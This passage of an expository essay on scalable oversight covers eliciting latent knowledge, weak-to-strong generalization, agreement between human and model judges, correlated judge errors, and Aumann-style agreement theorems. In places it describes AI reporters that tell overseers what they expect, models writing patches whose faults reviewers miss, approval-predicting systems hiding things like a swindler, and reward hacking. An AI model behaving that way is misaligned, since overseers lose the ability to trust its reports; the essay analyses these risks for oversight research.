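The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that outsiders submitted after the original report. One, from Sam Marks, was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly between similar events. In a series of robberies, for example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the undisturbed room. Raising the screen takes one second in the first robbery, half a second in the second, and so on, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames of video. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost the same event, so a direct translator describes them in almost the same way. A simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine robberies but reports that all is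 well in the tenth.

The penalty requires a way to tell when two situations are nearly the same, and the simplest is to compare the AI's activations. But an AI might store its knowledge as something like a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" into a sentence barely changes the list but completely changes its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly. The Alignment Research Center gave the idea a prize because it withstood every counterexample published by then, and then described this new one.

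These counterexamples show how a method could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. The original report's goal was a method that works however the AI reasons, so one plausible failure was enough to reject a proposal. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. Someone who only wanted a method that works on the next generation of models could reasonably keep several of the rejected ones, especially in combination.

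### How alien an AI's concepts might be

The direct translator has a better chance if the translation is short, and Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree about whether it is. In a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the natural world that it has to predict. He expects less overlap between its concepts and ours when they concern actions, and the least when they depend on the thinker's own workings.

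Yudkowsky's example of a human concept that an AI may lack is "easy to understand". How easy something is depends on the effort it takes, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead have seven categories based on which methods solve a problem. Reviewers care whether they can follow a patch as well as whether it works. On Yudkowsky's account, a coding model might share a reviewer's concept of a lost booking, which is a fact about the database, but have no concept that matches the reviewer's idea of readable code. Whether the model shares the reviewer's concepts could therefore differ from one part of a verdict to another.

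Lucius Bushnaq replies that representing human values would help an AI even if its only task were to predict people, because people's behaviour depends on what they value and on what they think they value. He compares this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is much easier for someone who knows the right answer. Similarly, to predict that the reviewer will miss the lost booking, a model may have to represent both the fault and the reviewer's failure to notice it. A human simulator built on such a model would have the right verdict available internally but still report the wrong one.

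Another participant in the discussion questions whether the AI's ontology matters, since a capable AI can talk to people and predict their answers. If it were unclear what counts as "the company" in an instruction to improve a company, the AI could predict how a person would settle it, whatever concepts it used to make the prediction.

Wentworth, who says he is playing devil's advocate, answers with the example of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could predict the sounds a person would make in reply to any question, and choose its own sounds to achieve its goal, without using human concepts. Its goal would still be defined in terms of quantum fields, so what it was improving might match the human idea of a company in ordinary cases but differ badly in unusual ones. According to a further comment, this AI can rely on a person's approval only while there is a person whose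 reactions it can predict. When nobody is watching, it has to extrapolate what a person would approve, and nobody has checked that extrapolation. Ebenezer Dukakis objects that this is the familiar problem of whether a model generalises to new data, and that someone could always be present. The second point seems hard to reconcile with how people use AI, since much of its value comes from work that nobody has time to watch.

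A simpler reply to the objection, which doesn't depend on quantum fields or alien concepts, is that predicting approval is different from being guided by it. A swindler may know exactly what a customer would and wouldn't agree to, and use that knowledge to decide what to hide. A related argument arose after the release of GPT-4, which seemed to follow human directions fairly well. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* examines whether this should change the minds of Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about how hard it is to align an AI's values. The post begins with a disclaimer that it does not accuse them of having thought AIs wouldn't understand human values, and whether AIs would understand those values was never the main point in dispute.

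Whether a model shares reviewers' concepts or only predicts their verdicts matters more when it writes patches than when it judges them. An LLM judge only produces verdicts, so it is already useful if it accurately predicts what careful reviewers would say, whatever its internal concepts are. For a model that writes patches, the same knowledge can help it write patches that reviewers would be glad to have, or patches whose faults they won't find.

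Chess provides some evidence on whether people can learn concepts from a system stronger than they are. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games. In *PNAS* in 2025, Schut and colleagues reported that they had extracted concepts from its activations and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters by showing them positions together with AlphaZero's choices. The grandmasters got better at solving positions that illustrated those concepts. This somewhat favours Wentworth's side, since training without human examples had still produced ideas that people could learn. But four players are a small sample, and the researchers selected concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people would struggle to learn. Chess also has an agreed definition of winning, while there is no agreed definition of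 a good summary.

### Whether a model copies its supervisor's mistakes

Experiments on *weak-to-strong generalization* bear more directly on the human simulator. Burns and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In place of a human supervisor, they used a weak model trained on the task. It labelled new examples, and they trained a much stronger model on those labels alone. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises the result: a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor could recover a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, as a perfect simulator of it would, and the strong model would score 90% with correct labels, then a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

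So the strong student did not just learn to predict its supervisor, although its training rewarded exactly that. Researchers have offered several explanations. The student may represent things that the supervisor can't. It may have been under a stronger penalty for complexity, or have stopped training before it absorbed all the supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* looks for a mechanism that needs none of these advantages by studying a student that has the same capacity and training rule as its supervisor and is trained until it stops improving.

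*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theoretical framework in which the student improves because it is unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes. A separate line of work measures how much the student gains, and finds that the gain correlates with the *misfit*, which is how far the student's predictions end up from the labels it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the central inequality of these misfit analyses, which Charikar and colleagues introduced:

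student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε).

Here ε is a remainder that is small in favourable cases. Suppose a supervisor scores patches from 0 to 10 with an average squared error of 4. If the average squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's (the misfit) is 1.5, and ε is 0.2, then the student's error is at most 4 − 1.5 + 0.2 = 2.7. If the student reproduces the supervisor's scores exactly, the misfit is zero and the inequality does not guarantee any improvement.

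A developer who wants a judge better than its supervisors should therefore expect it to disagree with them sometimes. An LLM judge that agreed with its reviewers on every verdict would repeat all their errors. Disagreement alone doesn't show that the judge is better, because a student that answered at random would also have a large misfit, and its ε would be large too. The *Bregman* paper adds that these analyses often assume the student can learn the correct answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* objects that the theories typically don't guarantee the effect for practical training methods such as gradient descent. It also cites a result by Wu and Sahai in which, depending on the conditions, the student either generalises well or does no better than guessing.

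Which of a supervisor's mistakes the student copies may matter more than how many the supervisor makes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) treats the student as a filter that lets only some of a supervisor's errors through. This filtering can change which supervisor is best for a given student and which supervisors are redundant. A developer who weights several supervisors by their errors before filtering can do arbitrarily worse, in relative terms, than one who weights them by the errors that get through.

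Suppose an LLM judge can be trained on either of two reviewers' verdicts. The first reviewer presses the wrong button at random on 15% of patches. The second is wrong only on the 10% of patches that lack a lock they need, all of which he approves. With enough examples, the first reviewer's errors largely cancel out because they are hard to learn as a rule, whereas the second reviewer's follow a simple rule that a capable model can learn very well. The judge may therefore be more accurate if it is trained on the first reviewer's verdicts, even though he makes more errors.

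The clinic's reviewer made the second kind of mistake. If most reviewers overlook simultaneous users, hiring more of them will not help, because the student will still be trained on labels that share the same error. The experiment by Burns and colleagues may also understate how likely copying is with human supervisors. A large language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, including many reviews by people who missed something, so it may reproduce a person's typical mistakes more easily than a small network's.

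## How closely human and model judges agree when measured

Before relying on an LLM judge, developers usually have it rate outputs that people have also rated, and count how often the verdicts match. This count can mislead, because if nearly all the clinic's patches are good, a judge that approves everything without reading any code will match the reviewer nearly every time. Researchers therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

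### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of outputs on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose the reviewer and an LLM judge each approve 180 of the same 200 patches, and their verdicts match on 170 of them, or 85%. Two judges who each approved 90% of patches at random would both approve 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement, p_e, from the observed agreement, p_o, and divides by the largest difference possible:

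κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is low here because most of the judges' agreement is on patches they both approve. Each judge rejects 20 patches, but they have only 5 rejections in common. For a clinic that wants to catch faulty patches, the 85% agreement rate is a poor measure of how well the judge can stand in for the reviewer.

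Many judges rate on an ordered scale, such as one to five points. *Weighted kappa* measures agreement on such a scale and gives more weight to disagreements between ratings that are further apart. It usually squares the distance, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same output, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole set. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skipped outputs. For the 200 patches, alpha is also about 0.17. With numerical scores, the disagreement is the squared difference, so alpha falls if one judge is consistently harsher. Suppose one judge gives three patches 4, 6 and 8 points, and another gives them 1, 3 and 5. The judges rank the patches identically,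 but D_o is 9 and D_e is 11.8, so alpha is only 0.24.

None of these statistics measures accuracy. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, can have different kappas. With equal numbers of good and bad patches, their kappa is 0.36 (68% agreement) if their mistakes are independent and 1 if their mistakes are identical, in which case the second verdict adds no information.

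An LLM judge's agreement with a fallible reviewer also doesn't show how accurate the judge is. If the reviewer is right about 80 of 100 patches and the judge disagrees with him on 20, the judge could be right about all 100 if those 20 are the reviewer's mistakes, or about only 60 if he was right on all 20.

### Agreement by kind of task

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as finding up to 80% agreement with human evaluators, mainly when people had a clear preference. High figures like this became one of the main arguments for replacing human raters with models. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later studies show that agreement depends heavily on what the judge rates.

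For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, experts in each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work produced for the same request. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI also trained a model to make these comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves.

Agreement is much higher when the judge only has to check facts. In *MKA* (2026), another test of AI systems on professional tasks, human raters and an LLM judge checked details such as whether a computed value fell within a stated tolerance. People agreed with one another on 99.8% of checks, and the judge agreed with them on 96.2%. That is far higher than 66%, but the judge is further behind people in relative terms, since it disagreed with them on about one check in 26, while they disagreed with each other on about one in 500.

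Three other studies cover a wider range of outputs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares LLM judges with human annotators on several existing datasets. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) rates how well chatbots support users' control over their own decisions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests three inexpensive LLM judges from 2026 alongside Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict but writes no text.

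The studies use different measures, so the figures in this table are best compared within a row. The last column gives the figure for the best judge tested by Yang and colleagues, and the average across four judges for Rao and Callison-Burch.

| What the judges rated | Measure | People with people | Model judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual checks on professional work (*MKA*) | Percentage | 99.8% | 96.2% |
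| Choice between pieces of professional work (*GDPval*) | Percentage | 71% | 66% |
| Choice between two responses to an instruction (Yang and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Answers to technical questions (Yang and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Support for users' agency (Sturgeon and colleagues) | Alpha | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Essays by language learners (Rao and Callison-Burch) | Weighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.18 |
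| Long answers to everyday questions (Rao and Callison-Burch) | Weighted kappa | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Single turns in a conversation (Rao and Callison-Burch) | Weighted kappa | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Whole conversations (Rao and Callison-Burch) | Weighted kappa | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Model judges agree with people less closely than people agree with each other on tasks where human agreement is very high. On the other tasks they often match or exceed the level of human agreement, though the essays are a clear exception.

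Noise in individual ratings helps explain how a model can agree with people's average rating more closely than another person does. In the study of users' agency, 468 online workers rated 900 chatbot responses, with about five workers to each response. OpenAI's o3 reached an alpha of 0.583 with the workers' average score, while individual workers reached 0.320 with the average of the others. An individual's score contains personal noise, such as the effect of a misread sentence or a bad mood, which averaging largely cancels out. Suppose each worker's score is a shared view plus personal noise with twice the variance. One worker's scores would then correlate at 0.47 with the average of four others, while a judge that reported only the shared view would correlate at 0.85 with the average of five.

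So o3 predicted the average worker better than another worker did, but this doesn't establish that o3 was right, because the shared view could be mistaken. Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat the workers as a source of truth either, and when the researchers inspected disagreements themselves, they tended to side with the LLM judges. People with relevant expertise, such as teachers for the educational questions, might have agreed with each other more and with o3 less.

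Jev and the three LLM judges appear to have applied different standards to the essays than people did. They matched the human label exactly on only 13–30% of essay ratings, compared with 51% for individual human raters. All four also gave lower average ratings than people did on six of the seven kinds of output with graded scales, including the essays. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the judges' written instructions. A teacher of English learners, for example, may routinely forgive a missing article. A second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, matched the individual human raters' 51% on the essays in one of its configurations.

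Rules that ignore the text can also match human labels fairly often. For the long answers to everyday questions, Rao and Callison-Burch tried a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. It matched the human label 68.1% of the time, and none of the judges did significantly better or worse. Individual human raters matched the others' rounded average only 55.4% of the time. For replies by AI assistants, a rule that gave every reply the same ratings was right 60.0% of the time, while Jev and the three LLM judges were right between 39% and 55% of the time. A developer who saw only percentage agreement could prefer these rules to a judge that reads the text.

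A judge's verdicts may be inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two responses in a deliberately difficult set of comparisons, MiniMax-M2.7 changed its choice 14.7% of the time, and Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge they tested, 32%. These changes have nothing to do with quality, and developers can reduce their effect by showing each pair in both orders.

### Where agreement breaks down

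Judging a debate is harder than checking a fact, partly because the judge has to follow how each argument answers the one before it. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, collected 51 debates, most of them between a person and a language model. Five professional annotators rated the reasons and arguments and chose a winner, and then four language models rated the same transcripts. Agreement among the annotators, measured by average weighted kappa, was 0.86 on the arguments but only 0.41 on who had won.

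The models' weighted kappa with the annotators ranged from 0.0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question. The paper describes this as near-chance agreement, which is fair for the weakest results but understates the best, which came from GPT-4o. People called 24% of the debates a draw, while GPT-4o called 2% a draw and two of the other models never did. In 73% of cases, people chose the side whose arguments they had given more points, compared with 55% for the models. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Grading a debate is also a different task from using one to find the right answer.

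Some questions have no single human verdict for a model to match. Radharapu and colleagues collected questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where they had records of people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% had chosen the same side. The five models they tested were fairly neutral when they answered the questions directly, but were much more likely to favour one side when they judged two short arguments for opposite sides, even though they could declare a tie.

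Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges gave priority to reasoning and presentation, so a judge that favoured an argument may have preferred the better-written case without favouring its conclusion. But if developers use such verdicts as training rewards, the model in training still learns to take the side the judge favoured.

Average agreement can hide a judge's failure to reflect minority views. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A judge that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with a random person 60% of the time. It scores higher than a person, although it never gives the verdict that 40% of people hold.

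People mostly agree on what counts as a correct mathematical proof, but an expert can take days to find the error in a flawed one. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, accepted 212 of its responses. Mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of these and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 solved the problem Erdős had intended.

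The remaining 50 relied on a valid reading of the problem that missed its point and often made it trivial. In some cases the database had miscopied the problem, and in one case Erdős himself had misstated it. These proofs were correct but of low quality, which a judge cannot detect by checking only their steps.

The mathematicians graded only responses that the verifier had passed, so nobody can calculate its overall agreement with them. If all 488 rejected responses were wrong, the verifier and the mathematicians would have agreed on the technical correctness of 551 out of 688 responses, or 80%, with a kappa of about 0.39. When bad outputs greatly outnumber good ones, as they do on hard problems, a verifier can agree with experts about most outputs even though most of the outputs it approves are flawed. A developer who plans to use only the approved outputs needs to know what share of those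 are good.

The human grading was imperfect too. Most of the first-round graders were not experts in the relevant field, and the team accepted some noise in exchange for speed. The experts then spent more effort checking whether a solution was new and answered the intended question than checking whether it was correct. Feng and colleagues counted nine new solutions and later reduced this to five, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports four.

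Aletheia's results come from December 2025, and AI systems have since become much stronger at mathematics. In August 2026, according to *Notes on Generative AI*, OpenAI released results on ten open problems with certificates in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With such a check, a judge doesn't need to look for flawed steps. But it would not have caught the 50 proofs that missed the point of the problem, because a computer can also verify a proof of the wrong statement.

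Ordinary proofs still need readers, and AI-written ones can mislead them. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 mathematicians to referee 39 AI-written solutions to unpublished research problems, with two or three referees for each solution. The referees often found that the solutions worked out the routine parts in meticulous detail but passed over the hardest steps, sometimes with a claim that they followed from "standard arguments". A judge that treats detail as a sign of care could approve such a proof because its easy parts are detailed.

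There is evidence that some judges do respond to detail in this way. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Jev came within three percentage points of GPT-6's accuracy on tasks where a judge can find the verdict directly in the text, such as checking an answer against supplied evidence. It trailed by 7–28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where the judge has to work something out, and by 13.5 points on pairs in which the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Jev and GPT-6 disagreed about 69 items in a difficult benchmark. Human reviewers who didn't know which judge had given which verdict sided with GPT-6 on 57 of them and with Jev on one.

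Every LLM judge that Li and colleagues tested on long prose without a reference answer performed close to chance, yet remained confident. The clinic's patch is closer to the logic puzzles, because its fault isn't visible in the text.

### Matching ratings and different justifications

Judges who agree on a rating may still disagree about why the output deserves it. Two cybersecurity experts might both rate an explanation of phishing three out of five, one because it leaves out forged sender addresses and the other because a beginner couldn't follow it. A developer trying to improve the explanation would need to know which problem to fix.

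*Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026) compares the written justifications of two cybersecurity experts and two language models that used the same rubric to evaluate 71 short texts. It uses cosine similarity to measure how close each pair of justifications is in meaning, and entropy to measure how varied their content is. The models' justifications were more alike than the experts' were. The experts' justifications also varied more, even when both experts had given the same rating.

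This study was exploratory, and its two experts can't represent a profession. Language models also tend to write in similar ways, so their justifications may look alike even if they based their ratings on different features of the text. Both people and models may also write down reasons that aren't the real ones behind their ratings.

A judge can also be right about an answer while missing a problem with the method. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had experts with doctorates review 300 AI-written solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts judged that 35.2% of the solutions used an invalid shortcut. The researchers deliberately included many solutions that an automatic screen had flagged, so this figure doesn't estimate how common shortcuts are.

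Ren and colleagues describe a problem in which a model had to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, then multiplied primes near that value until the product matched. Someone checking only the answer would approve it, but Ren and colleagues count the method as a shortcut because the model skipped the number theory the problem was meant to test. Their verdict depends on what the owner wants. An owner who only needed the numbers could reasonably be satisfied, because no other set of primes has the same product.

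Ren and colleagues also built a panel of language models to detect shortcuts. It agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions but found only 61% of the shortcuts. A detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the experts on about 65% of solutions. The panel's kappa works out at roughly 0.45. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the study has no measure of how closely experts agree with each other.

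### Mistakes that model judges share

Taking a majority vote of several LLM judges can compensate for the unreliability of one, but the benefit shrinks as their errors become correlated. Five judges that are each right 80% of the time produce a majority that is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent. If the error correlation is 0.95, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, the majority is right only about 80% of the time.

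Yang and colleagues measured this correlation by asking the same judge for several verdicts on each item, with enough randomness in its output for the verdicts to differ. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax judges. With the smallest Qwen3 model, a single verdict was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five was right 48.2% of the time. Juries of models from several developers also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

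Rao and Callison-Burch found that quite different kinds of judge often make the same errors. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated these errors. As a result, sending the cases on which Jev was unsure to an LLM judge improved accuracy very little, though it saved money.

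These judges also agreed more with each other than with people on every kind of output with a graded scale. On replies by AI assistants, for example, their average weighted kappa was 0.66 with each other and 0.31 with the human labels. Sturgeon and colleagues found the same pattern, with alphas of 0.72–0.80 between LLM judges and 0.58 between o3 and the average worker.

These comparisons count any departure from the human label as an error, which is questionable when people disagree. If the labels are noisy, or the raters followed an unwritten convention, several judges could make the same "error" by applying the written rubric correctly. Questions with a known right answer avoid this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions and measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With four options, models choosing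 randomly among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the study uses a version of kappa that corrects for this. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them even if their errors were independent, and only agreement beyond that level counts as similarity. On this measure, similarity rose strongly with capability, especially among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

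Part of the trend may have a harmless explanation. *Correlated Errors* points out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may give those more often. Both studies also predate the current generation of models, although the errors that Rao and Callison-Burch found in September 2026 suggest that the overlap persists. Goel and colleagues worry that people will leave more of the checking to other models as models' mistakes become harder to find. If the overlap keeps growing, those other models will be increasingly likely to make the same mistakes.

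## What an exchange of opinions can guarantee

The judges in these studies gave their verdicts separately. If the clinic's reviewer and a coding model disagree about a patch, they could instead share their estimates of how likely the patch is to lose bookings, revise them, and repeat until they agree. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when such an exchange must end in agreement and how long it can take. Their theorems guarantee much less about whether the agreed estimate is accurate.

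### Why two ideal reasoners cannot knowingly disagree

Bayesian reasoners assign a probability to every possible state of the world and update these probabilities correctly when they learn something. Two of them have a *common prior* if they would assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. A fact is *common knowledge* between them if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. The basic result, proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), is that if two such reasoners have a common prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

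Aumann showed with an example of four equally likely states that it isn't enough for each to know the other's number. Suppose someone has installed one of four versions of the clinic's patch at random, and versions 1 and 4 lose bookings. The reviewer can tell only whether it is one of the first two or one of the last two, and the model can tell only whether it is version 4. Each knows what the other can tell.

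| Installed version | Loses bookings? | Reviewer's possibilities | Reviewer's probability of a fault | Model's possibilities | Model's probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | No | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | No | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the installed version is 1. The reviewer's probability is 1/2, the model's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But the model can't rule out version 3, and if version 3 were installed, the reviewer wouldn't know whether the model's probability was 1/3 or 1. The model therefore doesn't know that the reviewer knows its probability, so the two probabilities are not common knowledge and can differ.

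The proof is short. Let P be the smallest set of states that both parties commonly know to contain the true one. P splits exactly into groups of states that the reviewer can't tell apart. If it is common knowledge that his probability of a fault is q₁, then it is q₁ in every one of those groups, so the probability of a fault across the whole of P is also q₁. P splits exactly into the model's groups too, so the same probability must equal the model's number, q₂. Since both calculate it from the same prior,

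q₁ = P(fault | P) = q₂.

### How the exchange reaches agreement

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two people who take turns announcing their probabilities will always reach agreement if they have a common prior and each could have only finitely many different pieces of information.

In the example, the reviewer starts with 1/2, which gives the model no new information. The model answers 1/3, as the reviewer expected, but this answer establishes for both that each has ruled out version 4. If the version were 3, the reviewer could now identify it and would change his answer to 0. He repeats 1/2 instead, so the model rules out version 3 and changes its answer to 1/2 as well.

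Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also constructed cases in which both parties repeat the same conflicting estimates for any chosen number of rounds, then suddenly agree. Someone listening would think the discussion had stalled.

People usually can't do this kind of reasoning. A LessWrong review, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, describes someone who hears that the other person's probability is now 70% and doesn't know what to infer from it. The reviewer advises sharing the observations themselves.

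A probability also reveals little about the evidence behind it. In another of Aumann's examples, two people are predicting a coin's next toss and at first consider every possible bias equally likely. Someone who has seen one toss land heads gives heads a probability of 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. Similarly, a model that gives the clinic's patch a 2/3 chance of failing may have found one suspicious line or simulated thousands of bookings. Two ideal Bayesians with a common prior over how much evidence the other has could still agree, but they might need several rounds.

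### How many messages it takes

A guarantee of eventual agreement is of little use if the conversation lasts for centuries. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), expected this to be the real obstacle and found that it wasn't. He considered two agents with a common prior who estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a patch will fail. They (ε, δ)-agree if their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Aaronson proved that they reach this point after at most

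1 / (δε²)

messages if they take turns to announce their estimates. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 messages. The number of possible states doesn't appear in the bound, so it is the same whether the agents are reasoning about forty facts or forty million.

The proof tracks the average square of each agent's estimate. Suppose the model's estimate is 0.5, and the reviewer's next message will move it to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The average square rises from 0.25 to 0.29, an increase of 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 move. As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message increases the larger of the two agents' averages by more than δε². Neither average can exceed 1, so the agents must agree within 1/(δε²) messages.

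The messages can also be very short. Each agent could send only "high", "medium" or "low" to show how its estimate compares with that of an outsider who had heard the whole conversation. The number of messages needed is still of order 1/(δε²), though with a much larger constant.

Ideal Bayesians expect to persuade each other more fully than most people in an argument do. If the reviewer gives the patch a 5% chance of failing and the model replies with 90%, the model should expect the reviewer's next estimate to be 90% on average.

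Aaronson also notes that his analysis does not depend on whether the agents' estimates match external reality. The probability 1 − δ comes from the agents' own prior. If the reviewer and the model both start out almost certain that two receptionists will never save at the same time, they can agree quickly and confidently on an estimate that is far too low.

### Starting from different priors

Aumann cites John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson makes a related argument that, whatever caused two people's priors to differ, one can go back to a time before it happened and treat everything since then as evidence. It is hard to see how this would work for a person and a language model, since they have no obvious earlier time when their beliefs were the same.

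A common prior also has to include how likely the evidence is in good and bad patches. Otherwise, the same evidence can move the reviewer and the model apart. Suppose both start with a 50% probability that a patch is good, then see that it has long, detailed comments. If the reviewer thinks such comments are twice as common in good patches as in bad ones, he moves to 67%. If the model treats them as twice as common in bad patches, it moves to 33%.

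Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, analyses agreement without a common prior. For one task and two agents, a human H and a model M, the agreement criterion is

Pr( | E_H[f | Π_H] − E_M[f | Π_M] | ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ.

Here f is the quantity they are estimating, and Π_H and Π_M are what each knows by the end of the exchange. Each expectation uses that agent's own prior. Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is of order

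D + 1 / (ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states of the task.

If forty yes-or-no facts describe a patch, D is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. For ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 10,000, so nearly all of the bound comes from D. Ignoring constants, the bound is about a billion times Aaronson's 1,000. At one message a second, 1,000 messages take about 17 minutes and 1.1 trillion take about 35,000 years. The second term is probably larger than necessary, because Nayebi takes it from a theorem of Aaronson's in which δ isn't squared, but this hardly affects the total.

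The bound depends on D, the number of states, because of the first stage of Nayebi's procedure. In that stage, the agents exchange messages until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior. They then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's analysis. The proof relies on disagreement always producing messages that let at least one agent rule out more states, which can happen only a limited number of times with D states.

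An exchange of opinions seems to guarantee agreement only if the agents still have something to reveal. Suppose the reviewer and the model have exactly the same evidence, but one started at 20% and the other at 60%. Announcing these numbers doesn't rule out any states, so two Bayesians would stay at 20% and 60% however long they talked. They could agree only if at least one abandoned their prior, which the rules of probability don't require.

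An upper bound also doesn't show that the exchange has to take this long. In a later version, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves lower bounds as well. With M tasks and N agents, any procedure needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits in some cases. This doesn't depend on D, and for one task, two agents and ε = 0.1 it is about 13 bits before constants. D appears in a lower bound only for two or more tasks and for a particular class of procedures. These construct the common prior in a specific way, and each bit can shift the evidence by only a limited factor. In that class the bound is of order

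MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the priors are. If ν is 0.01 and D is 2⁴⁰, then Dν is still about 11 billion. A procedure outside this class might be much faster.

These bounds assume agents with unlimited computing power. For agents that have to estimate probabilities by sampling, Nayebi's upper bound on the time needed is exponential in D. Aaronson's procedure for such agents assumes that they share a prior. Its running time doesn't depend on the number of states, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which equals a billion when ε = δ = 0.1, and Aaronson says the procedure isn't practical.

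Nayebi also proves a lower bound that is exponential in D for one family of sampling procedures, using priors chosen to make the task hard. He concludes that reward hacking, in which a model raises its training reward without improving quality, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. A worst-case result about one family of procedures can't support so strong a claim. But his point that samples tend to miss rare failures applies to the clinic. If two receptionists save at the same moment once in 100,000 bookings, a sample of 1,000 bookings has about a 1% chance of including such a case.

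### Agreement that hides what the parties know

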